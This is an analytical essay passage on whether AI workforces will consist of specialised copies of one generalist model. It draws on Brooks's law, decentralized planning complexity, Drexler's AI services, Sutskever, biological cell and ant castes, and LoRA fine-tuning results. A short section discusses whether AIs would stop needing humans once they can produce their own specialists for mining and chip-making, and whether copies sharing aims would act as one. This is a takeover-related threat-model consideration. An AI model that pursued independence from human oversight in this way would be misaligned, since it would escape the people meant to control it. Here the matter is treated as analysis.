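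Copying most clearly reduces the time spent on training. Brooks imagines a project that should take three programmers four months, or twelve person-months. After two months they have finished only the first quarter, so nine person-months of work remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the experienced programmers spends a month training them. By the end of the third month, more than seven person-months remain, and five people have one month to finish the work.

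Now suppose the manager could add two copies of an experienced programmer. They would need no training, so five workers with two months each would have ten person-months for nine person-months of work. That would leave one person-month for dividing the job up again and for extra testing, which might or might not be enough. The advantage would shrink as the copies specialised, because each would learn things the others had not.

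The last two causes would logically remain, to some degree, because some tasks need the results of others. Nobody can test a finished program before someone has written it, and Brooks points out that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Copies might do each step faster, but the longest chain of dependent steps still sets a minimum time for the whole job, however loyal or numerous the copies are.

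Scattered information is a subtler problem, and there is a mathematical result about it. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies planning in advance for several agents that share a single reward. The agents have no conflict of interest, but each must act on only the part of the situation it sees.

With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete (NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time), which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Planning for one agent with incomplete information is also hard, but known methods can do it in exponential time.

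Bernstein and colleagues proved this with a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square of an enormous grid and must name a tile for it, without seeing the other's square. They lose if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. To be sure of never losing, both must already have the same valid tiling of the entire grid. Exact copies would name the same tile for the same square because they would carry the same plan, but they would still have to do the hard part, which is finding a plan in which all the tiles fit.

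This result covers perfect plans in the worst case, and real organisations manage with good enough plans. The extra difficulty also disappears if the agents can freely share everything they see, since they then face the same problem as a single agent.

Coordination also gets easier when the copies' tasks are independent. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, and the agents together can see the whole situation, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. Merely giving the agents a common goal state doesn't make it any easier. The remaining difficulty may therefore be small in practice, but shared aims alone can't eliminate it.

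How much information has to stay scattered depends partly on technology. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words, so decisions should rest with the people who have it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. It is more efficient for the managers to own the cafés if their knowledge of the neighbourhood can't be transferred, but ownership by headquarters may become more efficient if AI can turn that knowledge into data.

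In their model, it certainly does if central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the fraction of that value the manager could realise alone. This threshold is 2.5 for a manager who could realise half the value alone, and 1 for a manager who could realise none of it, in which case any gain from central direction is enough.

Headquarters must also be able to process all this information, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat as a separate requirement. A company that still needs specialised copies probably has no central model that can use everything the copies have learned.

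Some information exists only outside the company. Dwarkesh expects AI firms to become much larger than today's firms, but he still thinks their internal planning will need an outside test such as profit and loss, because a firm that grows too large may lose touch with the market. For example, a million copies could agree about a new product and still have to wait to find out whether anyone buys it.

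## The case for separate specialists instead of copies of one generalist

Even if copies could coordinate with almost no effort, one generalist would be a poor source of specialists if AIs built separately for each job did the work better. Several writers expect this. They agree that specialists will do most of the work, but doubt that the best ones will be copies of a single generalist.

### Proteins and laundry

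In the 2026 position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv deny that human intelligence is general. They want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

Their first argument is that resources are finite. A learner with a fixed amount of energy can spend it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy for each falls to zero. They conclude from this and the "no free lunch" theorems that no system could be good at every computable task. They are right, but the copying argument only requires a system to be good at a long list of useful jobs. With 1,000 jobs, each gets a thousandth of the budget, and a developer who expects to profit from another job can buy more computing power for it.

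Their argument from interference is more relevant. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks share structure. It can also cause "negative transfer", where the tasks compete for the model's capacity or pull its weights in opposite directions. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures through training and design choices specific to that problem. They expect any system that also has to fold laundry to be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures.

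Interference between skills is a problem when a single set of weights does every job. A fine-tuned copy avoids much of it because it can lose the skills its specialty doesn't need. But the copy keeps its parent's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections. If the best protein model needs a different architecture, fine-tuning a copy of a language model can't produce it. This is probably the best reason to build some specialists separately.

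Goldfeder and colleagues also answer an objection based on the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They accept the lesson and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they argue that a protein system will still benefit from working only on proteins. That is reasonable, but it also makes separate builders less important, because the owner of a generalist can build a protein specialist too if doing so takes little knowledge of proteins.

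*Your left brain doesn’t trade with your right* describes a harsher reading of the bitter lesson, in which specialised training on curated data can't compete with a universal learner trained on everything. In this view, each new general model absorbs the specialists' innovations and overtakes them while improving at everything else. The paper also describes the opposing view, that running costs and the amount of context a model can handle still limit a "single genius model". Even if a general model were the most skilled at every job, a small specialist might therefore be better value for many of them.

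Goldfeder and colleagues make one large exception. A general system could match the protein specialist if it specialised internally, for instance by sending different queries to different parts of the network or by containing dedicated submodels. They count existing models that route queries this way as evidence for their view. The exception makes their claim hard to test, because they could say that any generalist that matched the specialists had specialised internally. A generalist that keeps a set of fine-tuned copies arguably fits the exception too, since its copies are dedicated submodels stored in separate files.

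Turning copies of a generalist into specialists could suit the proposed goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Progress towards this goal is measured by how quickly the AI acquires new skills. A parent model would do very well on this measure if one copy became an excellent tax adviser after a day of fine-tuning and another became an excellent chemist just as quickly, even if their skills then levelled off below those of specialists that took longer to build.

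The paper also rejects a single model or architecture as the paradigm for AI, and argues that adaptation requires a diversity of models. But its main complaint is that researchers have crowded into one architecture and stopped exploring others. That is a reason for the field to try several kinds of parent, each of which could still copy itself. The paper opposes using one set of weights or one architecture for every job, but this leaves plenty of room for a fast learner that produces specialists. It also calls on developers to engineer the coordination between specialists instead of assuming it, which is a fair criticism of some versions of the copying argument.

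### Generality as a speciality

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has defended separate specialists for longer. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task. In the slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler explained how such a collection could be general. Research and development is a set of tasks, so AI services can automate it. A collection that can develop a new service whenever someone needs one can eventually do anything a general mind could, even though none of its members is general.

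A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which are broadly trained models that developers adapt to many purposes. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. If they adapt a foundation model instead, many of the specialists will be derived from the same model. In his own review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler granted that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but found that the abstract picture still fitted quite well.

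Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) includes large models in this arrangement by treating generality as one more speciality. Large models interpret what people want, keep track of the context and direct smaller models with more expertise in each field, much as the main contractor for an aircraft directs its suppliers. This role depends more on choosing the right questions than on being able to answer them.

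### What the budget for one large model could buy

Drexler supports this with a calculation. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. The best use of a training budget increases both in proportion, so

cost ∝ weights × tokens ∝ weights².

A model with ten times as many weights therefore costs a hundred times as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion weights, a developer could train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion weights each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have 5 trillion weights in total, ten times as many as the large one, and each would cost about a tenth as much to run.

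The arithmetic is correct, but each small model gets only a tenth as much text as the large one. If each small model trained on the full amount, it would need a tenth of the large model's compute instead of a hundredth, and the budget would be enough to train ten of them.

A cardiology model can do without most of the large model's training data on maritime law. It still needs the general training that all the specialists share, and Drexler's calculation leaves out the compute needed to repeat that training for each of them. Suppose the large model trains on 10 trillion tokens and each small one on 1 trillion, of which 800 billion are common material. The 100 specialists then train on 100 trillion tokens in total, and 80 trillion of those are the same 800 billion tokens repeated for each specialist.

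A developer could instead train one parent with 50 billion weights on the common material, copy it 100 times and train each copy on its own 200 billion specialist tokens. That takes 0.8 trillion tokens for the parent and 20 trillion for the copies, or 20.8 trillion in total, which is about a fifth of the compute.

Duplicated common knowledge also takes up space in the models. If it fills four fifths of each small model, only 10 billion weights are left for that model's speciality. The group then has 40 billion weights' worth of common knowledge, counted once, and 1,000 billion of specialist knowledge, which together are about twice the capacity of the large model. This figure gets closer to ten times if common knowledge needs less space.

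Drexler's calculation therefore supports using small specialists, but only weakly supports training each of them from scratch. He says in a footnote that fine-tuning avoids some of the drawbacks of specialising and works on models of any size, provided that training data can be found. This brings his position fairly close to the copying argument.

### Who has the expert data

Besides computing power, a specialist needs people who can decide where it would be worthwhile, choose its training data, judge its answers and recognise its limits. Drexler points out that the people who can do this for medicine or materials science work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. AI companies have concentrated on skills they can evaluate themselves, especially programming. It was easier for them to spend more money on one general model, and training a model on "everything" worked unexpectedly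 well.

He thinks this barrier is disappearing because fine-tuning services and AI assistants let experts make their own models. Cardiologists could produce a cardiology model without learning much about machine learning. This affects who owns the specialists more than where they come from, since a cardiology model fine-tuned from a company's foundation model is still a specialised copy of that company's model. The supply of data may also limit how many tokens a speciality can use, as there might not be 200 billion tokens of cardiology text worth training on.

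Drexler's best concrete example is Biomni, a system from a Stanford research group in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is a good example of a generalist directing specialised resources, but only some of the packages contain trained models, so it provides little evidence about whether separately trained models beat fine-tuned copies. For the wider industry trend, he reproduces a summary written by the AI model Claude. He hadn't checked the summary and tells readers not to cite it as fact.

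He also expects models from different groups to check one another's work, which makes the system more robust. Copies of one parent model would presumably be worse at this, because they would tend to share its mistakes. The advantage of separate models depends on how different they are.

### Sutskever on markets and niches

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company SSI, thinks that models from different companies are much the same after their initial training, because they learn from the same data, and that differences appear in the later stages. If he is right, buying specialists from several companies gives less variety than it seems, and a single company could get some of the same variety by training its copies differently.

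Sutskever made this point to Dwarkesh in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described the superintelligence he has in mind as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. It would learn its job after deployment, as a new employee does.

Dwarkesh suggested, as in the essay on automated firms, that instances of one model could learn every job in the economy and then combine what they had learned. The model would in effect become superintelligent without redesigning itself. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, and that its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and parts of it move slowly. He neither endorsed nor disputed the idea of combining what the instances had learned.

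Later in the interview, Sutskever predicted that AI companies would settle in different niches. One might be much better than the rest at some complicated area of economic activity, while another was good at litigation. Dwarkesh asked whether this contradicted the idea of an AI that can learn anything. Sutskever said the AI could still learn anything, but each company would have used a great deal of computing power and experience to become phenomenal at one thing, and its rivals wouldn't want to learn the same thing from the beginning.

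This explains why a company might stay out of a niche that a rival already occupies, but not why one company couldn't occupy every niche. Dwarkesh raised that objection next, saying that the first company to develop such a learner could assign an instance to every job before anyone else had begun. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way.

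He also thinks it most likely that several companies will create such AIs at roughly the same time. If so, the disagreement depends on how long the first company is ahead and how much it can train at once. Suppose that mastering a field takes six months and the leader has enough computing power for 50 fields at a time. With a year's lead, it could master 100 fields before its first rival started, but with a month's lead, it would still be working on its first 50, and rivals could choose from all the other fields.

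When asked about a million copies of himself doing research, Sutskever also said he expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. This objection is stronger against copies that all do the same research than against copies in different jobs. A thousand copies of a good tax adviser can serve a thousand clients without needing to think differently from one another.

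Another doubt is whether the parent generalises well enough. Sutskever compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does really well after 100. The second will probably have the better career. He thought that the models of late 2025 were like the first student, only more so, and generalised dramatically worse than people. A parent like that could still produce specialists, but each new job would take a lot of training, so copying the parent would save a smaller share of the total training.

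### Can a generalist build what it can't do?

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, has made a similar case against a single do-everything system, which Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). Like Hoel, Richards admits that the no-free-lunch theorems don't settle the matter, but he still thinks every system has to favor some tasks over others. He doubts that one system will ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with you about your grandmother's visit.

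Byrnes replies that it is much less obviously impossible for one system to build a system for folding proteins, another for managing traffic and another for manufacturing materials than to do all three tasks itself. A really general AI that didn't know how to fold proteins would download AlphaFold, and if AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the literature and try to invent it. The tasks have little in common, but Byrnes thinks that working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, takes much the same skills in every field.

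Byrnes's answer is "maybe" when he asks whether the mathematician John von Neumann could have built a state-of-the-art protein-folding system, given the relevant literature, a computer cluster and 30 years to work on each problem. An AI would have further advantages. It could clone itself and have one copy hire employees while another looked for land. If it were very bad at advertising, it could train a different AI that resembled the advertising executive David Ogilvy.

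Richards had granted some of this. He said an AI could in principle call on different specialists, as society does, but he wondered how far anyone should call the result general. Byrnes would readily call it general. *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk* also quotes Richards as imagining an AI that is very good at writing code and generates other AIs that are good at other things. He denies that its successors would be better at everything, since he thinks a better coder is only better at coding.

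The dispute is partly about the word "general" and partly about whether designing specialists is one skill or many. If designing a good protein model requires a protein scientist's judgement, a brilliant coder without it will produce mediocre models. Neither writer has much direct evidence.

Byrnes's reply makes it plausible that one generalist could supply specialists of every kind, but mostly not by copying. Only the clones are copies of the generalist. AlphaFold is a specialist that someone else built, and an imitation of Ogilvy trained by the generalist would be a new system that may not have any of the generalist's weights. Using specialists that aren't copies avoids the problem of inherited architecture, but it gives up the efficiency of shared training and any similarity in aims that copies might inherit.

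In Super Data Science Podcast's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023), Richards makes a separate argument from ecological niches, which concerns AI and people rather than specialists and generalists. He says that natural selection mostly favours species that complement one another, and that two species compete for dominance only when they occupy the same niche. He argues that because AI depends on people for electricity, computer chips and mining, an intelligent AI that wanted to survive would want people to survive too.

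Byrnes had already described the human niche as including living on every continent, walking on the Moon and inventing computers, and had asked what would happen when AIs could occupy it too. AIs' dependence on people, which reassures Richards, lasts only as long as they need people for jobs such as mining and chip-making. A generalist that could produce specialists in those jobs, by copying itself or building them, would need people much less.

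### Descent, ownership and aims

Specialists can share a parent model, an owner or aims, and they can share any one of these without the others. A hospital and a bank could both fine-tune the same foundation model, and the resulting specialists would have the same parent but different owners. The two sides in a lawsuit could hire instances of the same legal specialist from the same company, and those instances would have identical weights but opposing aims.

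A drug company could own a protein model and a language model that don't derive from the same original model, and use both to search for the same medicine. It could also rent the protein model and get the same result. Drexler notes that a model specialised in directing other models could command enormous AI resources with minimal capabilities of its own.

The arguments about architecture and duplicated training are about whether the specialists would descend from the same parent model. Sutskever's prediction could come true even if every company started from a copy of the same parent, because it is about who owns the specialists. None of these arguments shows whether the specialists would have the same aims, which matters most for whether they act as one.

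Whether separate specialists are more skilled also matters less than it first seems. If an outside model is the best at predicting how proteins fold, a generalist's owner can rent it for that job and use copies of the generalist for the rest. The group then keeps both its breadth and its peak skill, but one of its models has aims that came from someone else's training.

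## Cells and insect colonies as earlier cases of copies that specialise

A single person or animal can't escape the tradeoff by copying itself, but a fertilised egg copies itself into specialised cells as an animal grows, and many ant colonies raise sisters with very different bodies for different jobs. Biologists have measured some of the benefits and drawbacks of this specialisation.

### One genome, many kinds of cell

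Nearly every cell in a human body carries a copy of the fertilised egg's genome. There are about 400 major cell types, according to *The human cell count and size distribution*, and the largest cells are more than a million times the size of the smallest.

Cell types differ because different genes are active in them. A muscle cell and an insulin-making cell in the pancreas both have the genes for insulin, but only the pancreas cell uses them. In an embryo, signals from neighbouring cells activate some genes, and some of those genes produce proteins (transcription factors) that turn other genes on or off. Each round narrows what a cell can become. The biologist Conrad Waddington compared this process, called differentiation, to a ball rolling downhill into one of several branching valleys.

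Specialised cells generally keep usable copies of the genes they stop using, though biologists long suspected that these genes were lost or permanently silenced. In 1962, John Gurdon took nuclei from the intestinal cells of tadpoles and put them into frog eggs whose own nuclei he had destroyed with radiation. Some of the eggs grew into fertile adult frogs, so the intestinal cells must still have had the genes for an entire frog, as *Understanding and Modulating Immunity With Cell Reprogramming* explains. Exceptions include human red blood cells, which discard their nucleus, and some immune cells, which cut and rejoin parts of their DNA.

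Once a cell has specialised, it usually stays that type, even though it still has the instructions for becoming others. *Cell reprogramming* describes how researchers turned connective-tissue cells from mice into muscle precursors by making them produce a single transcription factor. In some animals that regenerate lost parts, specialised cells switch type naturally, as Buttitta (2016) notes in *Cell Fate*.

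Bodies also keep a few cells general. Human blood has at least 18 mature cell types, and Milsom (2018), in *The Deconvolution of Human Hematopoiesis*, describes how most of them come from the same stem cells through a series of commitments. *Measures of genetic diversification in somatic tissues* estimates that a person has about 200,000 of these stem cells, assuming they all divide symmetrically. *Mechanisms of blood homeostasis* (Goyal, Kim and colleagues, 2015) puts their combined output at more than 100 billion mature blood cells a day. That is about half a million a day per stem cell. Most of the multiplying is done by the stem cells' partly specialised descendants, so the stem cells themselves don't have to divide that often.

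### Clonal groups and the number of cell types

Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation. Natural selection can still favour this arrangement if the cells that do reproduce carry the same genes, so biologists have long expected closely related cells to cooperate more and specialise further.

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) tested this by comparing 168 species. In 149 of them, groups form when new cells stay attached to their parent, so all the members are clones. In the other 19, separate cells come together and may have different genomes. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages and none of the five non-clonal ones had become obligately multicellular, meaning they can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular body. If the nine cases had been distributed at random among the 17 lineages,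 the chance of all nine being clonal would have been about 1 in 110.

Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types on average, and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had about 100 times as many cells, but this difference wasn't statistically significant because species vary so much and multicellularity has few independent origins.

Nearly all the clonal groups grow from a single cell, so their members share a developmental history as well as genes. This might make it easier for them to develop into different types. Fisher and colleagues don't consider this a rival explanation, because it concerns which cell types are possible, not why natural selection favours them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the sixfold difference comes from shared interests and how much from easier coordination.

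Another complication is that living in water may explain part of the pattern that the earlier study attributed to relatedness. In a follow-up by Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, all eight lineages that became multicellular in water are clonal, and six of them are obligately multicellular. Of the six that did so on land, only two are clonal and only one, the fungi, is obligately multicellular. The fungi are clonal, as the relatedness theory would predict, but one case is very weak evidence.

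Being clonal doesn't guarantee much variety either. Land plants and fungi are both clonal, but land plants have about ten times as many cell types. Larger bodies have only slightly more types. The number of types rises roughly as the number of cells to the power 0.11, so a body with a thousand times as many cells has about twice as many types. These counts are rough because researchers differ in how they define a cell type.

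### Castes in ant colonies

Ants in a colony are relatives rather than copies. Sisters share on average three quarters of their genes by descent if their mother mated with only one male. But in most species a female egg can develop into either a queen or a worker, so one genome can produce very different bodies.

Qiu, Dai and colleagues (2022) followed this process in *Canalized gene expression during development mediates caste differentiation in ants* by measuring gene activity in more than 1,400 ants of two species. They scored each developing ant by whether its gene activity was closer to that of an average future queen or an average worker at the next stage. As the ants developed, the two castes' scores moved steadily apart and the variation within each caste shrank, much as happens when cells commit to a type.

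Some species also have several physical castes of worker, with bodies that stay different for life. In the leafcutter ant *Atta colombica*, the largest workers can weigh 60 times as much as the smallest. However, Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, gathered data on 794 species and found that 76% of those with caste data had only one worker caste, and none had more than four.

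Colony size seems to be the main reason some species have several worker castes and others have only one. Bell-Roberts and colleagues estimate that the ancestors of species with several castes lived in colonies of about 1,000, while the ancestors of species that kept one lived in colonies of about 280. A large colony has more kinds of work to do and is less likely to lose all its workers of one kind. The number of males a queen mates with, which affects how closely related the workers are, had no consistent effect. Relatedness may therefore matter more for whether a tightly knit colony evolves than for how many kinds of worker it later has.

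### Whether specialised insects work better

A colony can divide its labour without its specialists being especially good at their jobs. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, marked 1,142 ants from 11 colonies of *Temnothorax albipennis*, which has only one physical caste of worker. She filmed them doing four tasks: carrying the colony's young to a new nest, fetching honey solution, fetching dead flies and collecting sand grains for a wall. She measured an ant's specialisation in a task by the share of its trips that went to that task, and its efficiency by how long it took over its first two trips.

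Specialists were no faster than other ants at three of the tasks, and they were slower at collecting sand. Colonies also didn't give most of the work to their fastest ants, even though speeds varied widely. The quickest trip to carry young took 100 seconds and the slowest took 4,363.

The study measured speed, so specialists might have been better in some other way, such as watching for predators. Any improvement later in the session would also not show up in times for only the first two trips. And these ants can live for several years, so perhaps they all had enough practice already.

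Two later studies of other species had similar results. Santoro, Hartley and Lester (2019), in *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, attached radio tags to common wasps and analysed 848 foragers from three colonies. The more specialised wasps made fewer trips a day in two of the colonies, although specialisation explained less than 4% of the variation. Specialists also had lives about 6% shorter. Nobody assigned the wasps to their jobs, so something else about the specialists could have caused both results.

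McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, made Florida carpenter ants move their young by changing which end of the nest floor was warm. About 7% of the workers did half of the carrying, and those who carried most often were no faster than the rest. The researchers then removed the carriers every day for ten days. The remaining ants didn't take over, and by the tenth day all six experimental colonies had stopped moving their young in at least one of the day's two sessions. Control colonies that lost the same number of other workers kept going. When the researchers returned the carriers, the work resumed.

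These colonies depended on their specialists but got no extra speed from them. They may gain in other ways. Dornhaus suggests ants that stick to one job might waste less time switching between tasks, or that specialising might make it simpler to decide who does what.

The evidence that specialists are more skilled is much stronger in species with physical castes. In *Pheidole dentata*, large workers win more of their fights with foreign ants than small workers. In some species, large workers are better at cutting leaves but bad at caring for young. So among ants, growing a different body for a job clearly improves performance, but doing the job more often may not.

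### Signals, policing and cancer

The first drawback of this arrangement is that it needs signals to produce the right specialists. In ants, juvenile hormone is one of these signals. When Qiu and colleagues fed worker larvae a substance that acts like the hormone, the larvae became longer pupae. A substance that suppresses the hormone had the opposite effect on future queens. When the researchers suppressed a single ovary gene in future queens, some developed into forms between queen and worker, which would be of little use to a colony as either.

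Specialists may also reproduce when the group would be better off if they didn't. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, classified 546 ant species and found that only 42% have completely sterile workers. In most of the others, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males.

Whether other workers should tolerate these eggs depends on relatedness. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, and its relatedness to another worker's sons is half its relatedness to that worker. If the queen mated once, workers are related to each other by 3/4, so a worker is more closely related to another worker's sons (3/8) than to the queen's. If she mated with two males equally, the average relatedness between workers falls to 1/2, and a worker is on average equally related to both kinds of son.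 If she mated with more than two males, natural selection favours workers who destroy one another's eggs. This behaviour, called policing, can keep a colony of less closely related workers cooperating, but it takes effort and wastes eggs.

Cells in a body start out identical, which should prevent such conflict, but they accumulate mutations. Mouse blood stem cells gain about 45 a year, roughly three times the human rate, according to *Clonal dynamics and somatic evolution of haematopoiesis in mouse*. At 15 a year each, 200,000 human stem cells would together gain 3 million mutations a year. Most are harmless, but a mutation that makes a cell multiply faster will spread through the tissue even if it harms the body. *Deciphering cell states and genealogies of human haematopoiesis* found that in older people a few families of stem cells come to dominate blood production.

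Cancer is the extreme case. *Cancer across the tree of life*, a review by Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), treats it as a breakdown of five kinds of cooperation between cells: limiting growth, dying when necessary, dividing labour, sharing resources and maintaining their surroundings. The body puts a lot of resources into preventing this. It repairs DNA, makes damaged cells destroy themselves and uses immune cells to kill others.

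*Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cancer cells might also begin to cooperate in advanced cancers, with some limiting their own growth and supporting the ones that keep dividing. If so, the cancer is a group of specialised cells that descended from the body's own cells and now compete with it.

### Starting again from one cell

Most animals and plants remove these differences between cells by starting each generation from a single cell. Suppose one cell in a thousand carries a mutation that makes it take from the group without contributing. If 10,000 cells come together to form each new group, a typical group contains about ten of these mutants, which can live off the other cells. If each new group grows from one cell, 999 groups in a thousand start with no mutants. The remaining group consists entirely of mutants and will probably fail, because it has no contributing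 cells for them to live off.

Starting a body from a single cell removes differences between cells, but it also copies any mutation in that cell into the whole body. So it matters that the cells leading to eggs and sperm mutate slowly. Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice*, found that ordinary body cells have a mutation rate almost a hundred times higher. But some mutations help sperm-producing stem cells multiply and can harm the children who inherit them, as *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* describes.

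Like Shulman's resets, starting from a single cell discards whatever the copies have acquired. For example, a person who recovers from measles has immune cells that can recognise the virus for decades, and some of those cells have altered their own antibody genes to do it. The person's children don't inherit the altered genes.

The inherited genome improves as a source of specialists over many generations, because bodies with better livers or immune systems tend to leave more descendants. This selection acts on variation in the cells that lead to eggs and sperm, not on what a particular liver cell has been through. There are partial exceptions, since a mutation in a plant's branch can reach its seeds, and some chemical marks on DNA pass from parent to offspring. But no known process combines what a plant's roots and leaves have each acquired in a seed. Biology is therefore a good precedent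 for making specialists from copies of one original, but not for putting what several AI variants have learned back into one model.

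## How much a specialised copy gains and what it loses

A specialised copy of an AI isn't necessarily better at its job than its parent, just as ants that do one job more often than their nestmates aren't necessarily faster at it. Giving the copy and its parent the same tests shows whether the copy has improved. Comparing the copy with another company's model doesn't separate what the extra training added from what the parent could already do.

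### Three ways to specialise a copy

The cheapest way to specialise a copy is to put instructions and reference files in its context and connect it to tools such as a tax calculator. An expert might need a few days to write the material, and after that the main expense is having the copy read it. A copy that reads a 50,000-token manual for each of 10,000 tasks processes 500 million tokens, although developers can process a shared manual once and reuse the result.

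Deleting the files undoes the specialisation, and the same hardware can handle tax returns and contracts side by side. But the specialisation lacks depth, because judgement that takes thousands of attempts to develop is hard to write down.

An adapter adds a small set of new weights and keeps the parent's weights fixed. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights, *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with

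*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables, and training adjusts only those two. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, they have 131,072 weights between them, which is 0.78% of the number in *W*.

*B* normally starts as all zeros, so the copy at first behaves exactly like its parent. Removing the adapter later restores the parent. Because *B* has only 16 columns, the adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough to learn a format or a narrow task but may be too few for a large body of new knowledge. A developer can use wider tables, but they take more memory and training.

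Adapters are convenient for serving many variants. Since (*W* + *BA*)*x* equals *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*), a server can use the shared weights for every request and add each variant's small correction. A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A hundred separate variants would take 5,400 gigabytes, while one parent with a hundred adapters of the size above would take about 96.

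Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good work, which makes it more likely to produce each successive token of the example. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also train an adapter in either of these ways. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) adds a third method, training on people's preferences between answers. He thinks complete post-training, meaning everything after a model's first general training, is rapidly becoming too expensive for most groups at the frontier.

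RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a variant that the company trained with reinforcement learning on only 1,200 tasks. The training used 144 GPUs (the chips that run and train these models) for 18 days, or about 62,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $190,000, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

Full fine-tuning allows the deepest changes. The developer can go back to the parent model, but removing one unwanted effect while keeping the new skill is much harder. Every variant also has a full set of weights, so a variant with few users either occupies hardware that sits mostly idle or has to be loaded when a request arrives. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed five large variants for one training run in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, so they kept them in ordinary computer memory and moved them onto the GPUs one at a time.

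### Five specialists from one parent

Those five variants are unusually good evidence because they all come from one model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which works with text and images. Chang and colleagues made them to test Uni-MOPD, a method for combining specialists into one model. They tested each variant in five domains: science and mathematics problems (STEM), general questions about images, reading documents and charts, finding items such as buttons on a screen, and spatial questions a robot might face. The scores are out of 100 and averaged over 19 public tests.

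| Model | STEM | Images | Documents | Screens | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| STEM specialist | **72.9** | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 |
| Image specialist | 63.1 | **66.4** | 56.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| Document specialist | 71.5 | 61.3 | **79.6** | 76.1 | 53.3 |
| Screen specialist | 67.7 | 60.9 | 76.3 | **79.7** | 53.1 |
| Spatial specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 60.0 | **56.0** |
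| One broadly trained model | 64.7 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 51.5 |

Each specialist leads in its own domain and trails the leader everywhere else. Gains over the parent range from 5.0 points for the spatial specialist to 28.4 for the screen specialist, and average 12.8.

Specialising probably doesn't account for all of that gain. The last row of the table shows a single model that had supervised training in all five domains, and it averages 7.8 points more than the parent. Separate specialists add only another 5.0. Even that figure slightly overstates the effect of specialising, because every specialist had reinforcement learning and the broadly trained model had none.

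The document and screen specialists weren't narrow copies either, because both had supervised training in several domains before reinforcement learning in one. The document specialist started from the broadly trained model in the table. It gained 3.6 points over that model, less than half its 7.8-point gain over the original. The screen specialist started from a different model, but the broadly trained one scored 77.3 on screens, which suggests that most of the screen specialist's 28.4-point gain came before any specialising.

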